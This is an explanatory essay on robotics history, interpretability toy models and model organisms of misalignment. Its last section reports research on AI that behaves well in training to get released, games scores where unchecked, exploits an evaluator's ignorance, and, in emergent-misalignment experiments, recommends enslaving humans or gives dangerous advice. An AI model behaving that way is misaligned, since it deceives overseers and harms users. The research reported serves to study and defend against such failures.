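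### Lessons that stayed with one robot

Brooks and Stein reported in 1993 that it was difficult to carry lessons from one system to the next, which may also have held the robots back. They linked this difficulty to the lack of symbols, and explained the value of symbols by comparing them to the ones and zeros of digital circuits. An engineer who thinks in ones and zeros can ignore voltages and use the same design for adding numbers in many different machines. But the engineer sometimes has to consider voltages again, for example to fix a mechanical switch that bounces, turning on and off several times when someone presses it once.

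Brooks and Stein thought symbols could help people design a robot's higher abilities but could not explain how to get symbols from sensors. They wanted to combine symbols with methods that worked close to the sensors, like those used in the insect robots. They would use symbols to design Cog, but did not expect to find those symbols inside the robot.

Probabilistic robotics provides an example of a lesson that carries over from one robot to another. A new robot has different wheels and sensors, so engineers must work out new probabilities for each sensor reading and new error estimates for each movement, but the rule for combining them stays the same. By contrast, a wall-following layer can depend on the range of one robot's sonars and the speed of its wheels in ways nobody has written down.

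However, Brooks and Stein were also describing neural networks, which have since advanced faster than any other part of AI even though people still can't easily read what is in them. The training method carries over from one network to the next, so developers can reuse it with more data and a bigger network without knowing exactly what the last one learned. Brooks's method of testing one layer before adding another carried over too, but a person had to invent each layer. The lack of reusable lessons therefore did so much damage largely because the robots could not learn new behaviours for themselves.

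### Brooks's four candidates

By 2001 Brooks was asking a similar question about his field as a whole. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in *Nature*, considered why neither AI nor artificial life, which models processes such as evolution and reproduction, had made anything that people would mistake for a living thing for more than an instant. He offered four possible answers:

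| Possible cause | Brooks's example | His view in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| A few wrong parameters | Networks might need five layers of artificial neurons instead of three | Unlikely, because someone would have found better values by then |
| Too little complexity | Researchers have all the components but have not put enough of them together | Unlikely to be true of so many aspects of biology |
| Too little computing power | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching faster than earlier programs | Possible |
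| A missing idea | A simulation of bouncing balls that leaves out mass looks right until the balls collide | Possible, and impossible to foresee |

Of the competing explanations, Brooks wrote most about the possibility that researchers were missing an idea. The idea might be a new property of living matter, but he also considered a new piece of mathematics that would surprise nobody once they learned it, just as computation would not have surprised a good mathematician of the 1890s. In *Beyond Computation*, Brooks (2002) made this his working hypothesis. He compared researchers to astronomers before calculus, who could describe the planets' movements but not predict them well.

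Brooks's reason for dismissing wrong parameters turned out to be weak. Researchers can only stumble on better values if their computers are fast enough to try them. Brooks noted that the computing power available to an individual scientist had changed little between about 1975 and the early 1990s, because progress in chips had gone into giving everyone a computer. Since 2012, networks with many more than five layers have dominated image recognition, but the extra layers worked only with far more data and computing power and better training methods. His first three explanations were therefore not really alternatives, because faster computers let people build more complex models and find better parameters for them.

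Language models also depend on a new design, the transformer, which researchers invented in 2017. It is a way of arranging a calculation, and it came from engineering rather than the study of living things, although one could still call it the missing idea. It also leaves Brooks's question unanswered, because a language model, like Deep Blue, is not alive.

### Competence without a body

Large networks that learned from text eventually produced the kind of reasoning that Brooks had put at the top of his 1986 plan. Such a model divides text into pieces called tokens, with about 50,000 kinds for English, and represents each kind by a long list of numbers. Training gives similar numbers to tokens that occur in similar contexts. "Orange" may end up close to "red" in some respects and close to "fruit" in others, although the model has never had contact with an orange.

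By late 2026, language models often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also discuss plans, follow advice and hold conversations, which covers much of what Kirsh thought would require concepts. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

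The success of language models is strong evidence against the physical grounding hypothesis, which required a system to get all its knowledge through physical sensors and did not count typed input. Brooks accepted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that language models had succeeded without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had long expected them to need. Etzioni was right that AI research did not need robots as its foundation.

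A defender of grounding could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models' knowledge of oranges and stairs is grounded indirectly. That is true, and it may explain why text is so informative. But this hypothesis is weaker than the original, because it no longer requires the system itself to have a body, only that somebody had one.

Another reply is that the competence is not genuine. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) wrote that a transformer selects its response by statistical association and does not reason. That is hard to reconcile with the models' correct proofs for olympiad problems that were new to them. Marshall and Barron's worry that such systems are unreliable in situations unlike their training data is more persuasive for robots, whose mistakes can hurt people.

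Brooks argued from evolution that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move and sense. Machines have instead learned to reason without first learning to do either. That contradicts the order of work he planned, but it is compatible with his belief that moving and sensing are the hardest part.

### Why hands are still difficult

Brooks's 2025 essay is mostly about that hardest part, getting robots to handle objects. Researchers have tried since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close. Companies such as Tesla and Figure now hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands, much as other companies trained language models on text.

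He thinks video leaves out the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one sensitive type, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

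Brooks also argues that earlier successes of machine learning relied on groundwork that doesn't exist for touch. Speech recognition started from ways of compressing sound that telephone engineers had already tested on human listeners. Image recognition used cameras and a network design inspired by animal visual systems, and language models used writing. People have no established way to record a touch, send it and play it back. He adds, unexpectedly for the designer of Allen, that most current training teaches a robot to go straight from what it senses to its next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

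One of Brooks's readers objected that enough video might make up for the lack of touch, since sceptics had been wrong to say that machines could not master language without access to the things words refer to. The main difficulty, which the reader also saw, is that nobody has a collection of skilled movements as large as the internet's collection of text. Robots could also use other sensors, and Brooks told another reader that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras.

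Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, quoted in The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025), thinks general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. He and Brooks both have a commercial interest, since Velagapudi's company makes humanoids and Brooks's makes wheeled warehouse robots.

The Star also describes videos of humanoids from Figure and other companies folding laundry, putting away toys and sorting parts in a BMW factory. These videos don't refute Brooks's prediction that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He notes that human-like robot hands that manage one task on video don't generalise well to others.

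General-purpose language models can also control a humanoid body, at least in simulation. These systems learned language first and are only now learning to use a body, the reverse of the order Brooks had planned. But simulators calculate contact from simplified formulas, so success there is better evidence of planning and balance than of touch.

### The present case for insects

Some researchers still think robots should learn from insects. Marshall and Barron point out that a honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, yet it can navigate over several kilometres, choose between flowers and tell other bees where to find food. It learns to navigate its surroundings in about twenty minutes of structured flights around the hive. Meta's Llama 3.1 language models, by contrast, have between 8 billion and 405 billion weights, and even the smallest needs a powerful processor to run on a robot.

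Marshall and Barron attribute the bee's efficiency to the structure of its brain. Separate parts handle smell, vision and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and each suits the information it receives. A region called the central complex combines the results and represents the bee's position among the things around it. They conclude that insects have a single, coherent representation of the space around them and a basic model of the world. On this account, Brooks was wrong about insects when he took them as his models for robots without a central representation.

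The comparison with training times is less impressive than it looks, because a bee that needs only twenty minutes has inherited the results of about 600 million years of evolution. Marshall and Barron partly acknowledge this when they describe evolution as a massive form of pre-training. Marshall also works for Opteran, which develops this kind of technology. Still, a small robot with little power needs efficient navigation even if that never leads to language, so this modern defence doesn't depend on the step Brooks's programme never made.

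### Three claims that came apart

Brooks advised researchers to avoid representations, ground everything in a body and start with something simple. The robots combined all three ideas, but later results support some more than others.

Avoiding representations worked for reflexes but not for most other tasks. Stanley and later Roombas used maps, and insects appear to have something similar. But progress in machine learning supports Brooks's underlying complaint that researchers did the abstracting for their programs. Speech recognition improved when engineers removed their explicit models of speech sounds, and image recognition improved when they stopped telling programs to look for edges and shapes. The successful networks contain many representations, most of them learned in training.

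Grounding in a body was unnecessary for language and mathematics but may still be necessary for dexterity. Brooks's example is finding the right object in the inside pocket of a bag, where a camera is no help.

Starting simple worked as long as each stage was a smaller version of the next. Genghis's builders got it to walk over rough ground by adding to a program that already let it walk. Language models grew similarly. The smallest GPT-2 used 768 numbers for each token and the largest GPT-3 used 12,288, but both predicted text by nearly the same method, so developers could measure how performance changed with size. Brooks's steps from insect to iguana to cat to human changed the task each time, and he couldn't use success at one step to measure how far away the next was.

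## The case for toy models of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its output. Alignment researchers hope this will eventually reveal differences that don't show in a model's behaviour, such as whether it is honest or behaves well only when it recognises a test. Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model completely, so several of the field's main ideas come from toy models.

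Defenders of toy models argue that someone who completely understands a small network may learn what to look for in a large one. This is more modest than Brooks's hope that insect robots would lead to human-level intelligence, since the defenders don't expect a toy model to develop into a language model. Toy models are also useful for testing methods, because the researcher already knows what a method should find.

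### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came close to fully understanding one network, a single-layer transformer trained to do modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, but with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, instead of 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

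The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method. It places each number on a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. For a number a, it calculates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Standard trigonometric identities turn these values for a and b into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The network then scores every possible answer c by

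cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can have, only when c is the correct sum.

With a single circle, the best wrong answers score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, which scores 1. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5. The answer one too high gets 0.71 from the first circle but negative scores from the other four, for a total of about −2.

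The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the calculation. When they removed the five key frequencies (the values of k), the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies instead improved its performance slightly.

They could also explain the sudden jump. The circular method had been growing gradually while the memorised answers still dominated the output, so the test scores did not show most of the change. Training penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers.

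This interests alignment researchers because a dangerous ability might also form inside a model before it affects behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues designed their measurements after working out the method the trained network used. To give a warning, researchers would have to know what to measure before the ability appeared.

The result has carried over to some other small networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to other mathematical operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that did such sums with pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different methods for the same task, so even complete knowledge of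 one network may not apply to another that does the same sums.

### Five features in two numbers

Most neurons in the adding network worked with a single frequency, which made the network easier to interpret. Larger networks seemed messier. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to several unrelated things. If most neurons were like this, nobody could explain a network by labelling its neurons one at a time.

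*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigates a possible explanation. It treats a network as representing features, which are properties of its input such as the colour red or a dog's snout. A network may have more useful features than it has numbers to store them in. It can still store them all by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

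Their toy network receives a list of n features, x, and has to compress it into m numbers, h = Wx. It then tries to recover the original list using the same weights in reverse:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each column of W is an arrow that represents one feature in the compressed space. To calculate its output for a feature, the network measures how closely that feature's arrow aligns with the stored numbers and adds a constant from b.

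Training adjusts W and b to reduce the total error over many inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which determines how much a mistake about it costs.

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that had to represent five equally important features with only two internal numbers. They found that when each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, the network arranges the five arrows representing the features as a regular pentagon.

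The arithmetic is simplest if every feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1). Let each arrow have a squared length of 1.447 and let b be −0.447 for every feature. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447. Non-neighbouring arrows are 144 degrees apart, so they overlap by 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

If only one feature is present, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The output for each neighbour is 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The other two get −1.171 − 0.447, which is negative, so ReLU sets it to 0. The network therefore recovers all five values exactly from two numbers.

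The model makes mistakes when two features are present together. Two neighbours strengthen each other, so each gets 1.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 1.447. Two features that are not neighbours nearly cancel out. Each gets 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0, while the absent feature between them gets 0.447.

| Features present | Output for those features | Output for the others | Squared error | How often, if each is present 5% of the time |
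|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 77.4% |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.4% |
| Two neighbours | 1.447 each | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1% |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 each | 0.447 for the one between them, 0 for the rest | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| Three or more | Varies | 0 | Usually about 2 | 0.1% |

The average squared error is about 0.03. The network could instead reserve one number for each of two features and always output the average for the other three, but then its error would be about 0.14. The pentagon is better because it makes mistakes only on rare combinations of features. If each feature were present half the time, the pentagon's error would rise to about 1.5, while the simpler arrangement's would be 0.75. So superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent.

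In the actual experiments, a present feature could have any value between 0 and 1. No single b recovers all of those values exactly, and training produced a slightly negative b.

Elhage and colleagues expected real language models to contain many sparse features. They noted that these models had learned about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appeared far less than once in a million tokens. A model has too few internal numbers to reserve one for every such person.

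### Testing a method on known features

The pentagon also shows how a reasonable method can fail. Suppose a researcher tries to remove one feature from the network by deleting the part of the two internal numbers that lies along that feature's arrow. When either neighbouring feature is then present alone, its output is 0.86 instead of 1. When either of the other two features is present alone, its output falls from 1 to 0.05, so the deletion nearly erases those two features as well.

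A researcher might also assume that two features have related meanings because their arrows overlap. In the pentagon that would be wrong, since the features are unrelated by design. Elhage and colleagues warned that this could mislead someone who searched a language model for signs of deception by comparing directions. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two features would usually be much smaller, but many more features would overlap. A toy model shows that the problem can occur and what to check for, but not how serious it is in a particular language model.

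The two numbers in the pentagon only store features in compressed form, since no ReLU acts on them individually. Elhage and colleagues also built a toy network with a ReLU in the middle layer, which made its units neurons in the ordinary sense. Its task was to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron handled one feature. As features became sparser, more and more neurons handled several.

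The paper says that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". It says the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons will probably carry over, but expresses much less confidence about the geometric shapes.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores many features in overlapping directions and only a few are active at once, a second network may be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is such a network. It takes the internal numbers of the model under study, a, expands them into a much longer list, f, and tries to rebuild the original from that:

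f = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

Its training reduces

‖a − a′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each entry of f and try to describe what they have in common. The toy network compressed many known features into a few numbers, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse this kind of compression when the features are unknown.

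In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used an autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* summarises the results. The autoencoder found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in a predictable way, and many of the features also appeared in other models. The neurons were much harder to interpret than the features, with a median interpretability score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 14.

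The one-layer model was a kind of toy, so in 2024 the researchers tested whether the method worked on a large model, Anthropic's commercial Claude 3 Sonnet. They used autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text saying it was the bridge.

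In under two years, an idea that Elhage and colleagues had worked out in tiny networks led to a tool that found recognisable concepts in a commercial model. Brooks never had an equivalent success, because nobody used a lesson from Genghis to build a robot as capable as an iguana. But recognisable features don't necessarily help anyone make a model safer.

### How useful the features were

Sparse autoencoders lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The lost information could include what a safety researcher needs to find.

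Understandable features are also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. When researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the features scored about as well on some common measures as features from trained models. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the text itself.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, later ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025 the team published the results of a practical test in which it tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. Some of the requests were disguised in ways unlike anything in the training examples.

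The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, even on requests with unfamiliar disguises. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them and did well on similar new requests, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

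These results are some evidence against the idea that autoencoders recover the units a model computes with. If autoencoders did, one might expect a single feature, or a few, to represent harmful requests. But the results don't rule out superposition, because an autoencoder could be bad at finding overlapping features.

The comparison also favoured probes, which need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can use an autoencoder to find possibilities, because it needs no labels. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used autoencoder features to look for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders and their relatives were still among the main interpretability tools in late 2026. Researchers also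 used probes and separate models that describe internal activity in ordinary language.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

By then some researchers doubted that most networks needed untangling. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations of a model's behaviour based on neurons could be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. In one case, about 100 neurons were enough to control a behaviour.

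The best-known challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis, he argued that he and others had misread that evidence.

In one of the original examples, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. The researchers had supposed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, much as the toy network recovers a feature from its two numbers. Cammarata reported that no later neuron does this. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

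Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but he judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easily interpretable in the improved version, which had the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated ones.

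Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warned that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

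A more technical companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another Qwen model, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Their written descriptions of neurons also made it possible to distinguish, with 95 per cent accuracy, passages that activated a neuron from random text. They granted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

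Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's calculation. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to discussions of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, though the mixture might seem arbitrary to someone who looked only at the inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

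Critics replied that Cammarata had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. Even if every one of them had a clear label, nobody could follow 286,000 interacting neurons by reading. That seems to be a large part of the disagreement. Cammarata's evidence is about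 whether the parts make sense, while Hilton was talking about how much of the whole anyone understands.

Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies to this test too. He pointed out that a small rise in prediction error can reflect a large loss of ability, especially in a model that already predicts well. A rise of 2.9 per cent may therefore matter.

### What the new findings contradict

A network can store five sparse features in two numbers by representing them as directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training leads to this arrangement.

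The findings about neurons also don't directly test the part of a language model that most resembles the pentagon. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, and its neurons add to it. The list has far fewer numbers than there are kinds of token, so the model can't reserve a number for each kind. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

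The new findings do challenge the step from toy neurons to real ones. Elhage and colleagues believed that clean neurons were rare in large language models. The toy network with 40 neurons suggested a reason, because its neurons mixed more features as the features became sparser. They also supported the comparison by noting that InceptionV1 had more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Cammarata attributes those neurons to faults in the network's design. If he is right, that observation no longer supports the toy model. If neurons in large language models are mostly clean even though features in language are very sparse, the toy network is a poor guide to them.

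The toy's artificial data may explain the difference. In the main experiments, the features had nothing in common. A network that ran short of space could drop a feature or overlap it with an unrelated one, but it had no sensible way to merge two features into a broader concept. Sports cars and vans do have something in common, so a real network can use one neuron for both. This resembles Brooks's worry about a robot that comes to depend on matte walls and straight edges. Elhage and colleagues did run some experiments with correlated features, and wrote that these seemed essential for understanding real networks.

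Like much of the field, the toy model also assumes that each feature has a direction and that distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. Hewitt (2026) challenged this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by training a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. In the pentagon, applying a feature's arrow more strongly increases that feature's output and, beyond full strength, the smaller outputs for its two neighbours, but never makes another feature's output the largest. Hewitt searched for such a direction deliberately, so his result doesn't show that models normally store information this way. But it does show that a model can respond to a direction in ways the toy model would not suggest.

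### Mechanism, vocabulary or misleading picture

Superposition occurs in the toy network and probably also in the residual stream of language models, though the evidence for language models is less direct. It now looks doubtful as a general explanation of why neurons are hard to read.

The vocabulary has held up better. Researchers on both sides of the 2026 debate discuss features, sparsity, interference and polysemantic neurons, and the toy model gives several of these words a precise meaning. Linsefors, for example, could say exactly what she does and doesn't expect to find, and where. But she thinks superposition is not a very useful concept in practice, and sharing a vocabulary can make it harder for researchers to notice what that vocabulary leaves out.

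The picture of a neural network as a tangle misled researchers to the extent that it persuaded them to stop looking at neurons. Cammarata thinks this happened to much of the field, including himself. Training a second network to untangle the first, and studying that instead, makes sense if the first is a tangle, but if it isn't, researchers spent several years studying an imperfect substitute for a network they could have examined directly.

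It is unclear how much that detour set research back. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety tasks. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had the same weakness in Google DeepMind's test, so an earlier return to neurons might not have solved it.

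Defenders can also reply that the toy model wasn't what misled people. "Toy Models of Superposition" said it was unclear what would generalise, and the idea that neurons in real networks store unrelated things together came first from InceptionV1, a real network trained on photographs. The toy model showed that this was possible, and people who already believed it found the demonstration convincing.

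Their best reply may be how Cammarata found the mistake. Because InceptionV1 is tiny by 2026 standards, he could retrain it at many sizes, change one part of its design at a time and follow individual neurons as they developed. He then checked whether neurons in much larger language models looked similar. He was still using a simple system to learn what to look for in a complex one, but the simple system had been trained on real photographs.

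## The case for model organisms of misalignment

Researchers who build model organisms of misalignment want to experiment on language models as freely as Cammarata did on InceptionV1. Because they introduce the flaw themselves, they know from the start what is wrong with the model.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made the case for model organisms in 2023, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They complained that alignment researchers were choosing projects mainly on philosophical grounds, because nobody had an example of the most serious failures to experiment on. In one failure, a model performs well in training so that its developers will release it, and then pursues a different aim. In another, it behaves well where people check its work carefully and games its score elsewhere.

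Either failure would require several things at once, including an unwanted goal, a tendency to mislead people and some ability to distinguish training from use. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was a large part of why nobody had seen either failure. They proposed producing each ingredient separately and then combining them.

### How much help a flaw needs

At first the researchers would give a model all the help it needed, for instance by instructing it to misbehave. They would then withdraw the help little by little. The amount that remained necessary would be a rough measure of how far away the real problem was. The proposal describes four degrees of realism:

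| Conditions | What it shows if the flaw appears |
|---|---|
| Researchers train or instruct the model to misbehave | The model is capable of the behaviour |
| The training makes misbehaviour unusually easy to learn | The behaviour can arise in favourable conditions |
| The training resembles what developers normally do | It could arise in an ordinary product |
| The training is designed to discourage the behaviour | Ordinary precautions may not be enough |

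Hubinger and colleagues argued that the work would be useful whatever it found. If the failures were hard to produce, alignment would be easier than people feared. If they were easy to produce, researchers would have strong evidence to show governments, and they could test remedies on the models.

The second half of this argument is better than the first. A failed attempt may only mean that the researchers used the wrong method, or that the models they used weren't capable enough. Even an easy success in the first row of the table is weak evidence about how often misalignment arises by accident, because the researchers produced it deliberately.

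An obvious objection is that the researchers would be building dangerous models. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they would only be fine-tuning existing models (training them a little further), and that the models of 2023 could not do serious harm. They took this as a reason to start early. By December 2026 the reply was weaker for frontier models. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) listed cyber exploits against real people and systems among the things Claude and other AI systems had done. The reply still holds for the much smaller models that many of these experiments use.

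### From choosing a flaw to measuring a remedy

One of the proposal's examples involves an evaluator who prefers short answers and can't read Spanish. The question is whether a model trained to please this person will give a short, wrong translation when someone asks for Spanish. An experiment could go as follows:

1. **Choose the flaw.** The researcher decides what would count as having it, which here is a wrong Spanish translation from a model that can translate correctly.
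2. **Train it in.** The model's instructions describe the evaluator, and training rewards the answers this evaluator would prefer.
3. **Check that it is there.** A bad translation could be an honest mistake, so the researcher also asks for French, which the evaluator can read. If only the Spanish gets worse, the model is probably exploiting the evaluator's ignorance.
4. **Intervene.** The researcher might train the model further with evaluators who read Spanish.
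5. **Measure.** The Spanish should improve, but a request for Hungarian, which none of the evaluators can read, is more informative. A model that has only learned to take care over Spanish will fail it.

Planting a flaw also makes it common enough to measure. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a 2026 study of planted flaws, collects 960 answers from each model, four to each of 240 prompts. A model that misbehaves in 20 per cent of its answers should give about 192 bad ones, and about 96 after a remedy that halves the rate. A flaw that occurs without being planted, once in a thousand answers, would produce about one. The chance of seeing none at all would be 38 per cent before such a remedy and 62 per cent after it, so the researcher could hardly tell whether the remedy had worked.

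The experiments also need little computing time or data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), planting one flaw takes between 20 and 75 minutes on a single processor. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses about 1,000 examples to teach a model to game its score and only about 20 to make it flatter users. The study planted each flaw five times in models with 7 to 20 billion weights, using different random numbers each time to see how much the results depended on chance. Limited resources allowed only one run per flaw in models with 70 billion weights.

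### Emergent misalignment

The best-known model organism came from an experiment in early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of a user asking for code. In each one, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it.

The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some it recommended that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, because narrow training had caused broad misbehaviour that nobody had trained for.

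The 20 per cent figure is for questions that brought out the effect well. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

Their control experiments are more informative than either number. A model trained on secure code showed no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user asked for the code for a computer security class. That model also stayed aligned, so the apparent reason for writing the insecure code made the difference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model misaligned in this way can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so it has not simply lost its safety training.

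GPT-4o is large and outsiders can't inspect its weights, so Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the effect in small public models. Training on insecure code worked poorly. Even a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers only about 6 per cent of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. The team switched to training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were then misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion weights, though much less often in the smallest.

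They also reduced the change to the model almost as far as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight. A method called LoRA leaves a layer's table of weights, W, as it was and adds a simple correction. In the simplest version, known as rank one, a column of numbers b and a row of numbers a make up the whole correction, and for an input x the layer calculates

Wx + b(a · x)

The product a · x measures how strongly the input x points in the direction of a, and the layer adds b to its output in proportion to that product. A table with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns contains 70 million weights, but b and a together contain only 19,000 numbers. Turner and colleagues found that a single correction of this kind, in one layer, could make a model broadly misaligned.

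The change was small enough for researchers to study the cause directly. Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction associated with misalignment from one model. When they removed it from the activations of models trained on other bad advice, most of the misaligned answers disappeared. This is evidence that different narrow flaws can share a mechanism, at least in models that start from the same weights.

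It is still odd that a model trained on bad medical advice also becomes misaligned on other subjects. Soligo and colleagues confined the effect to medicine, but only by adding a penalty whenever training changed the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the broad change was easier to learn than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule instead. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

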